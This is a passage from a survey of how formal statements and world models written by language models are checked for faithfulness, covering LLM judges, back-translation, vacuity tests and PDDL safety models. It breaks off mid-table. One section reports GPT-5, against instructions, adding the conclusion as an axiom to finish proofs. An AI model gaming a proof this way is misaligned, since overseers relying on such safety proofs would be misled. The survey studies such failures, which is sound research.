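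These disproofs set a lower limit on the number of defects. With its best models, MAESTRO proved 669 of the 672 PutnamBench problems and disproved two. Any misformalized statements among the 669 have valid proofs, so a better prover would not expose them. Finding them requires comparing the formal statements with the original problems.

### What people checked in the Yang–Mills proof

The review of a proof by OpenAI in late 2026 shows how this works for a major result. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that its quantum version exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. OpenAI's models produced such a proof, including a version in Lean. The physicist David Gross chairs the group set up to interpret the result, according to the *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* from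 the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in California.

The computer had already checked the proof, so the group's five-member committee concentrated on its meaning. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 3 November 2026) describes the committee's tasks as checking that the Lean definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal version agreed with the informal account.

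Douglas and colleagues found a defect in the formal theorem that OpenAI had first offered as the test of its claim. The theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem of this kind states that an object with certain properties exists, and if the list of properties is too short, some other object may satisfy it. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

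The original formal theorem was true but too weak to establish the announced result, so the committee had to work out which properties would identify Yang–Mills theory and write stronger tests. OpenAI's construction passed them, so the announced result stood.

The committee also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on. Proof checkers don't check attribution either. The committee then released the rest of the material OpenAI had sent, including further Lean proofs, and marked each item as unassessed.

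## How well machines catch unfaithful formal statements

In the Yang–Mills review, a committee of experts compared the formal theorem with the announced result. Few formal statements get that much attention, so researchers have tried to automate the comparison. No sound verifier can make this comparison, because the original request is in ordinary language. The methods used instead include asking a model to compare the two texts, translating the formal text back into English, and testing what the formal statement implies.

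The simplest method is to show a model the request and the formal text and ask whether the two match, as Zhang and colleagues did to grade Lean translations. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tested self-checking directly by having OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex write specifications for programming-contest problems in Verus, a tool for proving programs correct, and then judge them. It compared the model's verdicts with the results of running each specification on test cases.

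| | Model accepted | Model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test cases (336) | 310 | 26 |
| Failed a test case (191) | 49 | 142 |

The model accepted 26% of the wrong specifications and rejected 8% of the correct ones. Keeping only the specifications it accepted would raise the share that are correct from 64% to 86%, so the self-check is useful. But 49 of the 359 accepted specifications were wrong, and there may be more, since test cases don't expose every error.

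Judges add less when other checks have already removed the easy errors. In *AuXSpec* (2026), judges read parts of specifications that had compiled and passed several layers of tests, and only 1.7% to 3.8% of their verdicts were rejections. Both the tests and the judge had missed every error that proving or human review later found. In two problems, the judge correctly rejected a specification, but the repair introduced a new error.

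### Reading the formal text without the request

Amster and colleagues argue that the request biases the judge. After reading a request to sort a list, for example, a model may assume that sorting is what the specification requires and overlook a gap. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore separates reading from comparing:

1. One model reads the formal text, without the request, and describes in plain English what it guarantees. Researchers call this back-translation.
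2. Another model reads the request and the description, without the formal text, and decides whether they express the same guarantee.

In one example, the request is to remove the front element of an array `a` and return the result as `c`. The Dafny contract applies to any array that isn't empty, and it makes this guarantee:

```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

Dafny counts positions from 0, and a slice leaves out its end position. If `a` is [5, 6, 7], the slice is `a[0..2]`, which is [5, 6]. The contract therefore removes the last element, while `a[1..]` would remove the first. The method's name, `remove_front`, matches the request, but the first model correctly wrote that `c` contains every element of `a` except the last. The second model compared this description with the request and reported the mismatch.

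To test the tool, the researchers built a benchmark of 3,234 pairs of requests and formal texts in Dafny, Lean and two other proof assistants, Isabelle and Rocq. They made most of the unfaithful pairs by damaging the formal text, for example by negating a theorem or changing a number. About a third of the pairs contain edits that leave the meaning unchanged, such as a double negation, so that a judge can't do well just by noticing that the text was edited.

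The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the descriptions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

| What the judge saw | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and formal text | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, plus a list of harmless edits and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Request, formal text, description and list | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
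| Request, description and list (claimcheck) | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The list alone accounts for 3 to 5 points of the improvement. Claimcheck scores 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than a judge that has the same list.

Further experiments support the idea that seeing the request causes bias. When the model writing the description was also shown the request, the share of unfaithful texts the judge caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, as would be expected if the descriptions had begun to echo the request. Removing the description and having the judge compare the request with the formal text directly lowered balanced accuracy by 2.8 to 6.0 points.

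For Lean, however, claimcheck scored higher than the single judge with the list but accepted more of the unfaithful statements, 11.6% compared with 4.1%. It scored higher because it rejected only about 13% of the faithful statements, while the single judge rejected 30%. If 40% of a developer's statements were faithful, about 92% of the statements the single judge accepted would be faithful, compared with 83% for claimcheck. A developer who can easily generate more statements would therefore do better with the single judge. For Dafny, claimcheck made both kinds of error less often.

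The advantage of back-translation also disappears with the strongest judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4% and 94.8% when given only the two texts. Adding a description to the list changed its score by at most a point. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much weaker judge, gained up to 27.5 points over its simplest prompt. The judge also saw the formal text in these runs, so it is unclear whether the fully blind version would help Gemini. A better judge can matter more than a better procedure. On Lean, Gemini scored 94.6% with the simplest prompt, while claimcheck with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.9%.

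The planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. In Isabelle, 92% of the unfaithful statements simply negate the original, as do 83% in Rocq. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, from a paper on the Mathesis system, that used Lean statements written by models and labeled by people. Back-translation did worse than a direct judge in that comparison, scoring 0.65 against 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both kinds of error. The comparison used an older model, DeepSeek-V3, but it gives reason to doubt that the gain from back-translation carries over to errors that models actually make.

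### Finding one defect and missing others

A judge can correctly reject a statement without finding everything that is wrong with it. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026), experts annotated 460 formalizations by linking each phrase of the original to the corresponding Lean text and marking whether the two agreed. Eight models then attempted the same task.

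GPT-6 Astra's verdicts on whole statements had a balanced accuracy of 93.1%, but it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Part of the shortfall comes from the format, because models often merged several phrases into one link. On average, the models missed nearly two-thirds of the defects in all three attempts. A repair loop that fixes only what the judge reports can leave other defects in place, so it has to check the repaired statement again.

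Many of the missed defects involved definitions from elsewhere in the source. For example, an exercise about a vector space in a linear algebra textbook may rely on an earlier convention that covers both real and complex numbers. One published formalization of such an exercise covered only complex numbers, a mistake that a checker can't detect from the exercise alone.

Feng and colleagues also withheld this surrounding material. This left 85 statements with several reasonable readings, so the judge couldn't know whether their formalizations were faithful. GPT-6 Astra recognized this in only 28.2% of cases. The researchers then tested each statement with context that made the formalization faithful and with context that made it unfaithful. GPT-6 Astra judged both versions correctly for 96.9% of the statements. So it could compare the texts well, but it usually made its own assumption when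 the context was missing. A user with an ambiguous request may therefore get a confident verdict based on a reading they didn't intend.

### Translating there and back

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, replace the final comparison of English texts with a proof:

1. A model translates a rule into a logical formula.
2. The model translates the formula back into English, without seeing the rule.
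3. The model translates that English into a new formula, without seeing the rule or the first formula.
4. A solver, a program that searches for situations in which given formulas are true, looks for a situation that satisfies one formula but not the other. If it proves that none exists, the formulas are equivalent.

When the formulas differ, a model decides which translation went wrong and repairs it, for up to three rounds.

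The solver reliably determines whether the two formulas are equivalent, but it doesn't compare them with the original rule. Suppose a rule requires drivers to signal before turning and before changing lanes, but the first formula covers only turning. An accurate back-translation and an accurate second formula will also cover only turning. The solver then proves that the formulas are equivalent, although both omit lane changes. More accurate translation in steps 2 and 3 makes this kind of error more likely to go undetected. The check works best on formulas that are confusing or hard to put into words, since translating them into words and back is likely to change them.

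The researchers tested the method on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Before repair, between 45% and 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the area of law. After repair, 85% of the traffic rules and 86% of the wildlife rules passed when Claude Opus 4.6 performed every step. With GPT-5.2 instead, 83% and 79% passed.

GPT-5.2 did worse partly because it placed the fault in the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic law and 97% for wildlife law. Its prompt included an instruction to examine the translations in order and stop at the first fault. In a new test on traffic law, removing that instruction reduced the share from 84% to 9%. When Claude located the faults and GPT-5.2 still did all the translating and repairing, 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the wildlife rules passed.

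Passing the solver's test is some but not strong evidence that a rule is faithful. The researchers used a small, separate language model to compare each rule with its back-translation. After repair, the model labeled the two unrelated or contradictory 1.4 to 2.5 times as often for rules that failed the test as for rules that passed, but it still did so for about 16% of those that passed. That share was about the same before repair, so the repairs don't seem to have produced agreement at the expense of meaning.

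This small model makes mistakes too, and the only human check covered 25 rules. One of the researchers, who didn't know the solver's verdicts, found a minor flaw in one of the 14 formalizations that had passed and in three of the 11 that had failed. A difference that small could easily be chance. Any of the three translations can cause a mismatch, and the other eight failures were false alarms about the first formula, which is the one a user would keep.

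### Testing numbers and looking for contradictions

Some formal statements have consequences that a computer can test without understanding the request. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) translated formulas from a standard reference, the *NIST Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, into Lean. They combined a language check with two mechanical ones and rejected any statement that failed at least one of the three. In the language check, GPT-5.5 compared the original with both the Lean statement and a back-translation by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

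The numerical check evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points. For example, the gamma function, which extends factorials to other numbers, satisfies

Γ(s)Γ(1 − s) = π / sin(πs)

At s = 1/4, both sides are about 4.44. If a translation had sin(s) in place of sin(πs), the right side would be about 12.70, and the check would fail. The check can't show that a statement is complete, because a formula that holds for all complex numbers would still pass if the Lean version covered only positive real numbers. It also doesn't apply to definitions, limits or infinite sums.

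The vacuity check takes a finished proof, replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement, and tests whether Lean still accepts the proof. If Lean does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the theorem's assumptions contradict each other.

The researchers added this check after a mistake in a theorem about the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. The theorem lists the function's zeros in one quarter of the complex plane by their distance from the origin, but the Lean version listed them by their horizontal coordinate. Some of these zeros come ever closer to the horizontal axis as they get farther from the origin. Swapping a zero's two coordinates gives another zero, so others come ever closer to the vertical axis. No zero therefore has the smallest horizontal coordinate, and the list can't have a first entry. Since no list meets the theorem's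 assumptions, Lean can prove anything about it.

Only the vacuity check caught the error in this statement. The language check and every other method in the comparison passed it, and Lean accepted the proof. GPT-5.5 had rejected all 20 statements in which the researchers planted impossible assumptions, so tests with planted errors can make a judge look better than it is.

The table compares the combined method with GPT-5.5 alone. ProofNet is a collection of undergraduate problems in Lean.

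| Statements and method | Wrong statements accepted | Right statements rejected (%) | Accepted statements that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own, combined | 5 of 289 | 45.1 | 4.8 |
| Their own, GPT-5.5 | 28 of 289 | 17.6 | 15.7 |
| ProofNet, combined | 14 of 204 | 14.7 | 9.2 |
| ProofNet, GPT-5.5 | 26 of 204 | 8.0 | 14.8 |

The last column depends on what share of the statements were wrong, which was 61% in the researchers' own set. The combined method accepted 1.7% of the wrong statements in that set, and GPT-5.5 accepted 9.7%. If 90% of a builder's statements were right, errors would make up about 0.3% of the statements that the combined method accepted and 1.3% of those GPT-5.5 accepted.

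The researchers' own set also favors their method, because it includes 100 statements from the project's log of corrected errors, and the numerical or vacuity check had originally found 76 of those errors. The smaller advantage on ProofNet is probably a better guide, although its statements came without proofs, which limited the vacuity check.

Any method that combines several checks will reject more statements, so part of the improvement could come from strictness alone. A comparison with LeanScorer, in which GPT-5.5 grades each part of a statement, suggests that strictness doesn't explain all of it. LeanScorer rejected even more of the right statements in the researchers' set (54.4%) and still accepted twice as many wrong ones.

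The numerical check was especially precise. Of the 173 statements it flagged in ProofNet and two other outside collections, only four were false alarms. Many of the flags, however, were due to errors in the source rather than in the translation. In the textbook statements that Zhang and colleagues released, the check flagged 41 translations that the dataset had labeled correct. All 41 had real defects, but most were accurate Lean translations of false textbook statements.

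One of these statements gives an upper bound for an error term. For the function eᶻ, it implies that some constant C satisfies |z| ≤ C|z|² for every z in the unit disk. Dividing by |z|² gives C ≥ 1/|z|, which no constant can satisfy as z approaches zero, so the statement is false. Every language judge approved the translation, and it was faithful. The numerical check tests whether a statement is true, not whether it matches what its author wrote.

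### Translating false statements

A faithful translation of a false statement must also be false. Some systems check a model's reasoning by translating each step into Lean and trying to prove it. If the translator corrects an error in a step, the system proves the corrected version and misses the original error.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, measured how often this happens:

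1. They took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had checked.
2. GPT-5.2 made a small change to each step to make it false. Three models judged that 97.8% of the changes had worked.
3. The system being tested translated the true and false versions into Lean.
4. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tried to prove or disprove each translation.

A translation has silently corrected an error if it turns a false step into a provable statement, and has introduced one if it turns a true step into a statement that the prover can disprove. Both problems can be detected without a model judging whether two texts mean the same thing.

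One step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, and the researchers made it false by changing the number 45 in it to 51. Kimina, a small model trained to write Lean, correctly made x a real number in the original step but made it a natural number in the false version. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became provable for the same reason the Fresnel theorem was.

All four specialized translators in the study often corrected false steps while translating them. Those that were better at translating true steps also corrected false ones more often. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training the systems to produce provable statements. Such corrections help when the goal is to prove theorems, but they get in the way when the goal is to find mistakes. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected false steps much less often.

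The test gives only a minimum for the number of unfaithful translations, because a system that turned every true step into "0 = 0" and every false step into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score. It also requires steps already known to be true or false, so it can help a developer choose a translator but can't check a new translation.

Language models acting as judges are unreliable at catching such changes. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), the judge caught obvious fabrications but missed subtler manipulation of the premises, though the study included only 29 unfaithful errors.

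### Auditing statements that people wrote

Models have found many errors in formal statements that people had already reviewed, including errors in 11 of the 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*. In that audit, Browning and colleagues checked each file with Claude Fable 5, then with GPT-5.6 Sol, and then with Claude Fable 5 again. They prompted the models to test special cases and to look for a short proof or disproof, since a famous theorem with a two-line proof has probably been misstated. People then reviewed the models' findings.

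The researchers corrected the mistakes before release, and nobody had found another by the time they wrote the paper. Other groups had proved 40 of the 50 formal statements by 2 October 2026. Those 40 are therefore true, though some could still be too weak.

Mei and Douglas found a higher rate of defects in 621 formal statements from six research projects. Their method flagged 373 statements, and expert review confirmed defects in 205, about a third of the collection. Another 149 flags were false alarms.

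These audits are valuable, but they don't measure how well a model checks its own work. The models hadn't written the statements, so they had no misreading of their own to repeat. Models also make many of the same errors, so auditing another model's work might be less productive than auditing a person's.

The Annals audit also gives no error rates. There is no false acceptance rate because nobody knows how many mistakes all three passes missed, and the paper doesn't count the objections that people dismissed. Measuring self-checking requires formal statements written by the model, reliable labels for them, and the model's own verdicts, all of which the test of GPT-5.3-Codex had.

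### Which checks add information

A check can catch a misreading only if its result depends on what the request meant. To see how the methods differ, suppose a model reads "at most" a given limit, in the earlier example about prices, as "less than" and writes a specification for counting the prices below the limit.

| Check | Likely result | Information it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The same model compares both texts | May repeat the misreading | A second look at the request |
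| Blind description and comparison | Catches the error if the judge reads "at most" correctly | A description that the request hasn't influenced |
| Round trip with a solver | Passes, because "less than" translates cleanly both ways | Whether the meaning survives translation |
| Vacuity check | Passes, because the specification isn't empty | Whether the assumptions can hold |
| An example from the user | Catches the error if a price equals the limit | What the user wants in one case |

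Numerical tests help with the gamma function because its values don't depend on how a model read the formula. A newly invented function has no such independent values, so someone has to supply them. The contest problems came with test cases, which the researchers used to find the 49 wrong specifications that GPT-5.3-Codex had accepted.

A solver can help choose a useful example. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that uses a solver to compare formalizations of the same requirement. If differences persist, the English probably has more than one meaning, and the solver can produce a specific case where the formalizations differ. For the prices, the case might be a limit of 20 and a price of exactly 20. The user can then say whether that price should count, without reading the formal text. But if every formalization contains the same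 misreading, the solver finds no difference and produces no case for the user to judge.

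## One system as builder and checker of a world model

A misreading in a formal statement is most dangerous when people rely on the statement to decide that a machine is safe. To prove that a robot won't cause an accident, a verifier needs a world model, which is a formal description of how the robot's surroundings behave. If one language model both writes and checks the world model, it can overlook its own mistake, and a proof that relies on the mistake can still be logically valid.

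### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of powerful AI systems should have to guarantee their safety instead of relying on tests alone. Testers can miss a serious failure, and conditions after release may differ from those in the tests. The proposed guarantee has three parts:

- A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain that description is.
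- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. It may produce a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

For a self-driving car, the world model would describe the vehicle, the road, the weather and the behavior of other people, and the specification would contain the driving rules. The car would have monitors to check whether the world model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup system if they don't.

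The paper ranks ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. For the world model, the levels run from 0, which means having no model, to 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world and no model is needed. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at Level 1. A model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited is at Level 3, even if a machine wrote it. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model correctly simplifies the laws of physics.

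Dalrymple and colleagues expect engineers to write world models by hand for controlled settings such as aircraft, but doubt that this will work for the economy or for human users. In those cases, a language model could write the world model as a program. They place such a world model at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it, and say the main difficulty would be making the world model's predictions accurate. AI could also suggest safety specifications, criticize them, and find cases where two candidate specifications give different results.

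So the proposal doesn't rely on a language model's approval of its own world model. But its guarantee depends more on the audit as AI does more of the work.

### Can a world model be accurate enough?

Andrew Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified properties of its onboard software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

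Dickson also doubts that anyone could model the most serious threats. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. He accepts that AI will help with proofs, but sees much less evidence that it will help with models or the measurements they need.

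A reader pointed out in a reply to Dickson's essay that the proposal includes much narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a guarantee needs a model of the machine and a description of the forbidden sequences, but no model of the human body. But it wouldn't cover a new pathogen that doesn't match the description.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the approach only moves the problem, because developers still have to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time studying the threats directly.

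Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection and give three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a guarantee covering n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Someone also has to estimate ε, and if the language model that wrote the world model does this, it may leave out the same danger again.

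The second reply is that an AI system that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. An AI system's ability to predict the world also doesn't give people a model they can read.

The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true only of the assumptions that someone thought to write down.

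The need for accurate models remains the main obstacle. AI systems now write long formal proofs, such as the one for Yang–Mills theory, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that sound simplifications of physical laws are challenging to construct.

### A valve that opens under pressure

The following invented example shows how a sound check can approve a dangerous action. A robot has to open a valve on a steam pipe. It must first vent the pipe, because opening the valve at high pressure would release hot steam. A language model writes this PDDL action:

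```
(:action open-valve
  :parameters (?v)
  :precondition (closed ?v)
  :effect (and (open ?v) (not (closed ?v))))
```

The precondition should also require low pressure:

```
  :precondition (and (closed ?v) (low-pressure ?v))
```

At the start, the valve is closed and the pressure is high. Under the correct rules, the robot has to vent the pipe before opening the valve. Under the faulty rules, it can open the valve immediately, and a planner that looks for the shortest plan will leave out the venting.

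VAL then checks the one-step plan. The valve starts closed, as the precondition requires, and ends open, as the goal requires, so VAL accepts the plan. That is correct under the rules it was given, but the robot releases the steam when it carries out the plan in the plant.

Now suppose the language model reviews the action. It left out the pressure condition because it assumed that operators always vent the pipe before the robot arrives. If it makes the same assumption again, nothing seems to be missing, and it approves the world model. A different language model that makes this assumption will approve it too.

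A separate safety rule could catch the error. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) distinguishes a feasible plan, which follows the rules and reaches the goal, from a safe one. Certain actions add to a danger count under stated conditions, and a plan is safe only if it is feasible and the count stays at zero. For the valve, the rule would add 1 whenever the robot opens it when the pressure isn't low, so the one-step plan would be unsafe. But if the same language model writes this rule under the same assumption, it may leave out pressure here too.

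### Why planted errors can mislead

Developers could test a checker by planting errors in a world model and counting how many the checker finds. In an illustrative example, a world model has 200 clauses, such as preconditions and effects, and 10 of them are wrong. The checker finds 80% of planted errors, so a developer who knew about the 10 wrong clauses would expect it to miss 2. But the checker is the same model that wrote the clauses, and it finds only 40% of its own errors, so it misses 6.

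The developer sees only that the checker found 4 errors and doesn't know that there were 10. If 4 is 80% of the total, there were 5 errors and only 1 is left. The test therefore makes the world model look even safer than the expected 2 remaining errors would.

A safety proof might use 50 of the 200 clauses. If the errors are spread at random, the proof will use at least one of the 6 wrong clauses about 83% of the time. The developer, who thinks only one wrong clause is left, would estimate 25%. A proof that uses a wrong clause no longer supports its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

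Planted errors are easier to find because someone makes them by changing a correct clause. If a developer deletes the requirement that the valve be closed, the model may notice, because it would have included that requirement itself. It never included the pressure condition, so it is less likely to notice that the condition is missing. GPT-5.5 likewise missed a real error with the Fresnel theorem, though it had always caught planted errors of that kind.

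A more realistic test would use mistakes that the same language model made in earlier world models and that experts or measurements later exposed. Even this test would probably overstate the checker's ability, because it would leave out mistakes that no one has found.

### How accurate are planning models written by language models?

PDDL is the best-studied language for world models of this kind. A PDDL description has two files. The domain file lists the actions with their preconditions and effects, so the valve error occurs there. The problem file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal.

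In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues had a language model write PDDL domain files, then corrected them using feedback from the validator VAL and from human experts. VAL found basic syntax errors, while the experts were mainly responsible for finding factual errors, such as missing effects. The experts didn't need to know PDDL because they could read the files translated into English.

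*Planetarium*, a 2024 benchmark, automated part of this comparison. As Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, it turns two problem files into graphs and tests whether they describe the same task. It can therefore detect a file that parses and has a solution but specifies the wrong goal. However, it covers only three classical domains and takes the domain file as given.

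Later studies show how much these standards differ. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B write problem files. Before training, 76.3% of the files parsed, but a planner could solve only 9.7% of those. After training on examples, 85.7% parsed and the planner solved 80.1% of those.

Rosa and colleagues also compared how often generated problems were solvable with how often they were correct. Each language model wrote a problem file and could revise it up to twice. The system accepted a file only if it parsed, fitted the domain, led to a plan that passed validation by VAL, and passed a check by a language model critic. The table shows the percentages for prompts without a solved example. "Same meaning" is based on the *Planetarium* test, and "same encoding" means that the file has the same objects, facts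 and goal as the reference file, apart from names.

| Model and benchmark | Accepted | Same meaning | Same encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, *Planetarium* | 50 | 27 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5, *Planetarium* | 100 | 93 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, *Planetarium* | 100 | 100 | 77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, time and quantities | 50 | n/a | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, time and quantities | 98 | n/a | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, time and quantities | 93 | n/a | 25 |

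Every file that GPT-4.1 mini wrote for *Planetarium* parsed, and 65% led to valid plans, but only 27% described the right task. GPT-5.5 did far better, but the system accepted all 59 of its completed files, including four that didn't match the reference in meaning.

The low scores for problems with time and quantities are harder to interpret. A file can describe the right task with different facts, as nearly a quarter of Opus 4.7's files for *Planetarium* did. The scores therefore don't show how many files were wrong, and no test checked whether the files described the right task.

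In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 mini was both the builder and the critic. The researchers checked 24 of the critic's verdicts by hand. It had accepted 9 of 17 faithful files and 3 of 7 unfaithful ones. Of the files it accepted, 75% were faithful, compared with 71% of the whole sample, so its approval was very weak evidence that a file was faithful. The sample is small and the model is weak, but this is direct evidence about one model in both roles.

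Accuracy can be high on narrower tasks. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six models translate video game testers' goals into PDDL. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96%, which still leaves about one goal in 25 wrong.

### Writing the whole model

A harder task is to write the domain file too, without a list of the relevant facts, preconditions or effects. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 106 problems in four domains. A planner made a plan from each finished PDDL description, and a simulator with the correct rules ran the plan. The table shows how many problems had each outcome.

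| Language model | Invalid PDDL | No plan found | Plan failed | Plan worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, no plan review | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 3 | 21 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 45 | 1 | 49 | 11 |

In the plan review, the language model read the original description and the plan, but not its own PDDL, and reported any step that seemed impossible. In one domain, a robot moves colored rings between pegs. The PDDL often allowed it to take a ring from underneath another, which is the same kind of error as the missing pressure condition. The review raised the success rate in that domain from 40% to 93%.

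This is good evidence for self-checking. A model that leaves a condition out of an action can sometimes detect the consequence when it reviews a plan. But the review didn't help everywhere, and each configuration ran only once. The review also raised average output from about 15,000 to 33,000 tokens per problem.

A working plan doesn't prove that the whole domain file is right. If the steam pipe happens to be at low pressure in the test problem, opening the valve immediately will work, and the missing condition will go unnoticed.

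### Errors that a planner cannot report

Many systems use a planner's failures to repair PDDL. Jiang and colleagues describe a delivery problem in which the language model left out the fact that two places are connected. The truck couldn't move, so the planner found no solution, and this failure helped the system locate the missing fact.

A missing precondition never causes such a failure. Removing a precondition only makes an action possible in more situations, so every plan that worked before still works. A loop that repairs PDDL until the planner succeeds therefore gets no signal that the pressure condition is missing. It might even delete a correct precondition to make a problem solvable.

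Test problems written by the same language model have a similar weakness. In *UniDomain* (2025), which builds domain files from demonstrations of robot tasks, a language model writes five test problems and revises the domain if a planner solves too few of them. If the model wrongly assumes that pipes are always at low pressure, all five problems may start with the pipes at low pressure. *UniDomain* also has another language model check a plan for violations of common sense, which may catch the error.

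If a correct domain file exists, researchers can test plans in both directions. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, calculate

½(a + b)

where a is the share of plans from the correct domain that work in the generated one, and b is the share of plans from the generated domain that work in the correct one. If the comparison uses the shortest plan from each version of the valve domain, the correct plan (vent, then open) works under the faulty rules, so a is 1. The faulty plan (open immediately) fails under the correct rules, so b is 0 and the score is 0.5. A low b shows that the generated rules allow too much, and a low a shows that they allow too little or leave out an effect.

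*SPAR* (2025), which generates domain files for flying robots, uses the same two tests. But both tests require a correct domain file, which someone modeling a new plant doesn't have.

Oswald and colleagues therefore tried to improve domain files with less information. They used plans known to work, but these can't reveal a missing precondition, because the plans still work when the precondition is left out. They also used landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every correct plan. Low pressure is a landmark for opening the valve, so a plan that never reaches low pressure would expose the error. An operator could supply this landmark without writing any PDDL.

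### Changing the premises to finish a proof

A language model could also make a safety proof succeed by changing the proof's assumptions. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested this with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. Each problem gave premises in English and asked whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain. The models wrote the premises as axioms in Lean and then tried to prove the conclusion or its negation. The axioms served as a small world model, and Lean could not check whether they matched the English.

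When the models wrote both the axioms and the proof, the researchers found no systematic cheating. The models' "true" and "false" verdicts were right 94% to 98% of the time when they could choose their answer. When the prompt told them which answer to prove, they reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases. Across these tests, 124 valid proofs led to wrong answers, but a judge model found unfaithful axioms in only 29 of them.

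Adding a hint to the prompt that a literal translation might not be enough raised the share of unfaithful axioms among the wrong answers from 16% (12 of 75) to 35% (17 of 49).

In another setup, the models had to write the axioms first and then prove the theorem without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts, despite an instruction not to. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, it added the conclusion as an axiom. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms at this stage, but it made mistakes when it first wrote them.

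In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof also needs the fact that those Olympics took place in Tokyo. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It still answered "uncertain", so it didn't present the proof as genuine. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made the premise identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial.

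A program that compares the axioms before and after the proof can detect GPT-5's change, but not DeepSeek-R1's error, because its axioms were unfaithful from the start. For a safety proof, developers can fix the world model in advance and reject any proof that adds to it. This would stop a language model from adding the assumption that the pressure is always low, but it wouldn't help if the fixed world model already contained that assumption.

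The experiment has limits. The judge missed some unfaithful axioms, and some correct answers may also have depended on such axioms. In the second arrangement, the models could not go back and correct their axioms, which may have encouraged GPT-5 to add new ones.

### Four ways to check a world model

| Checker | What it can find | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
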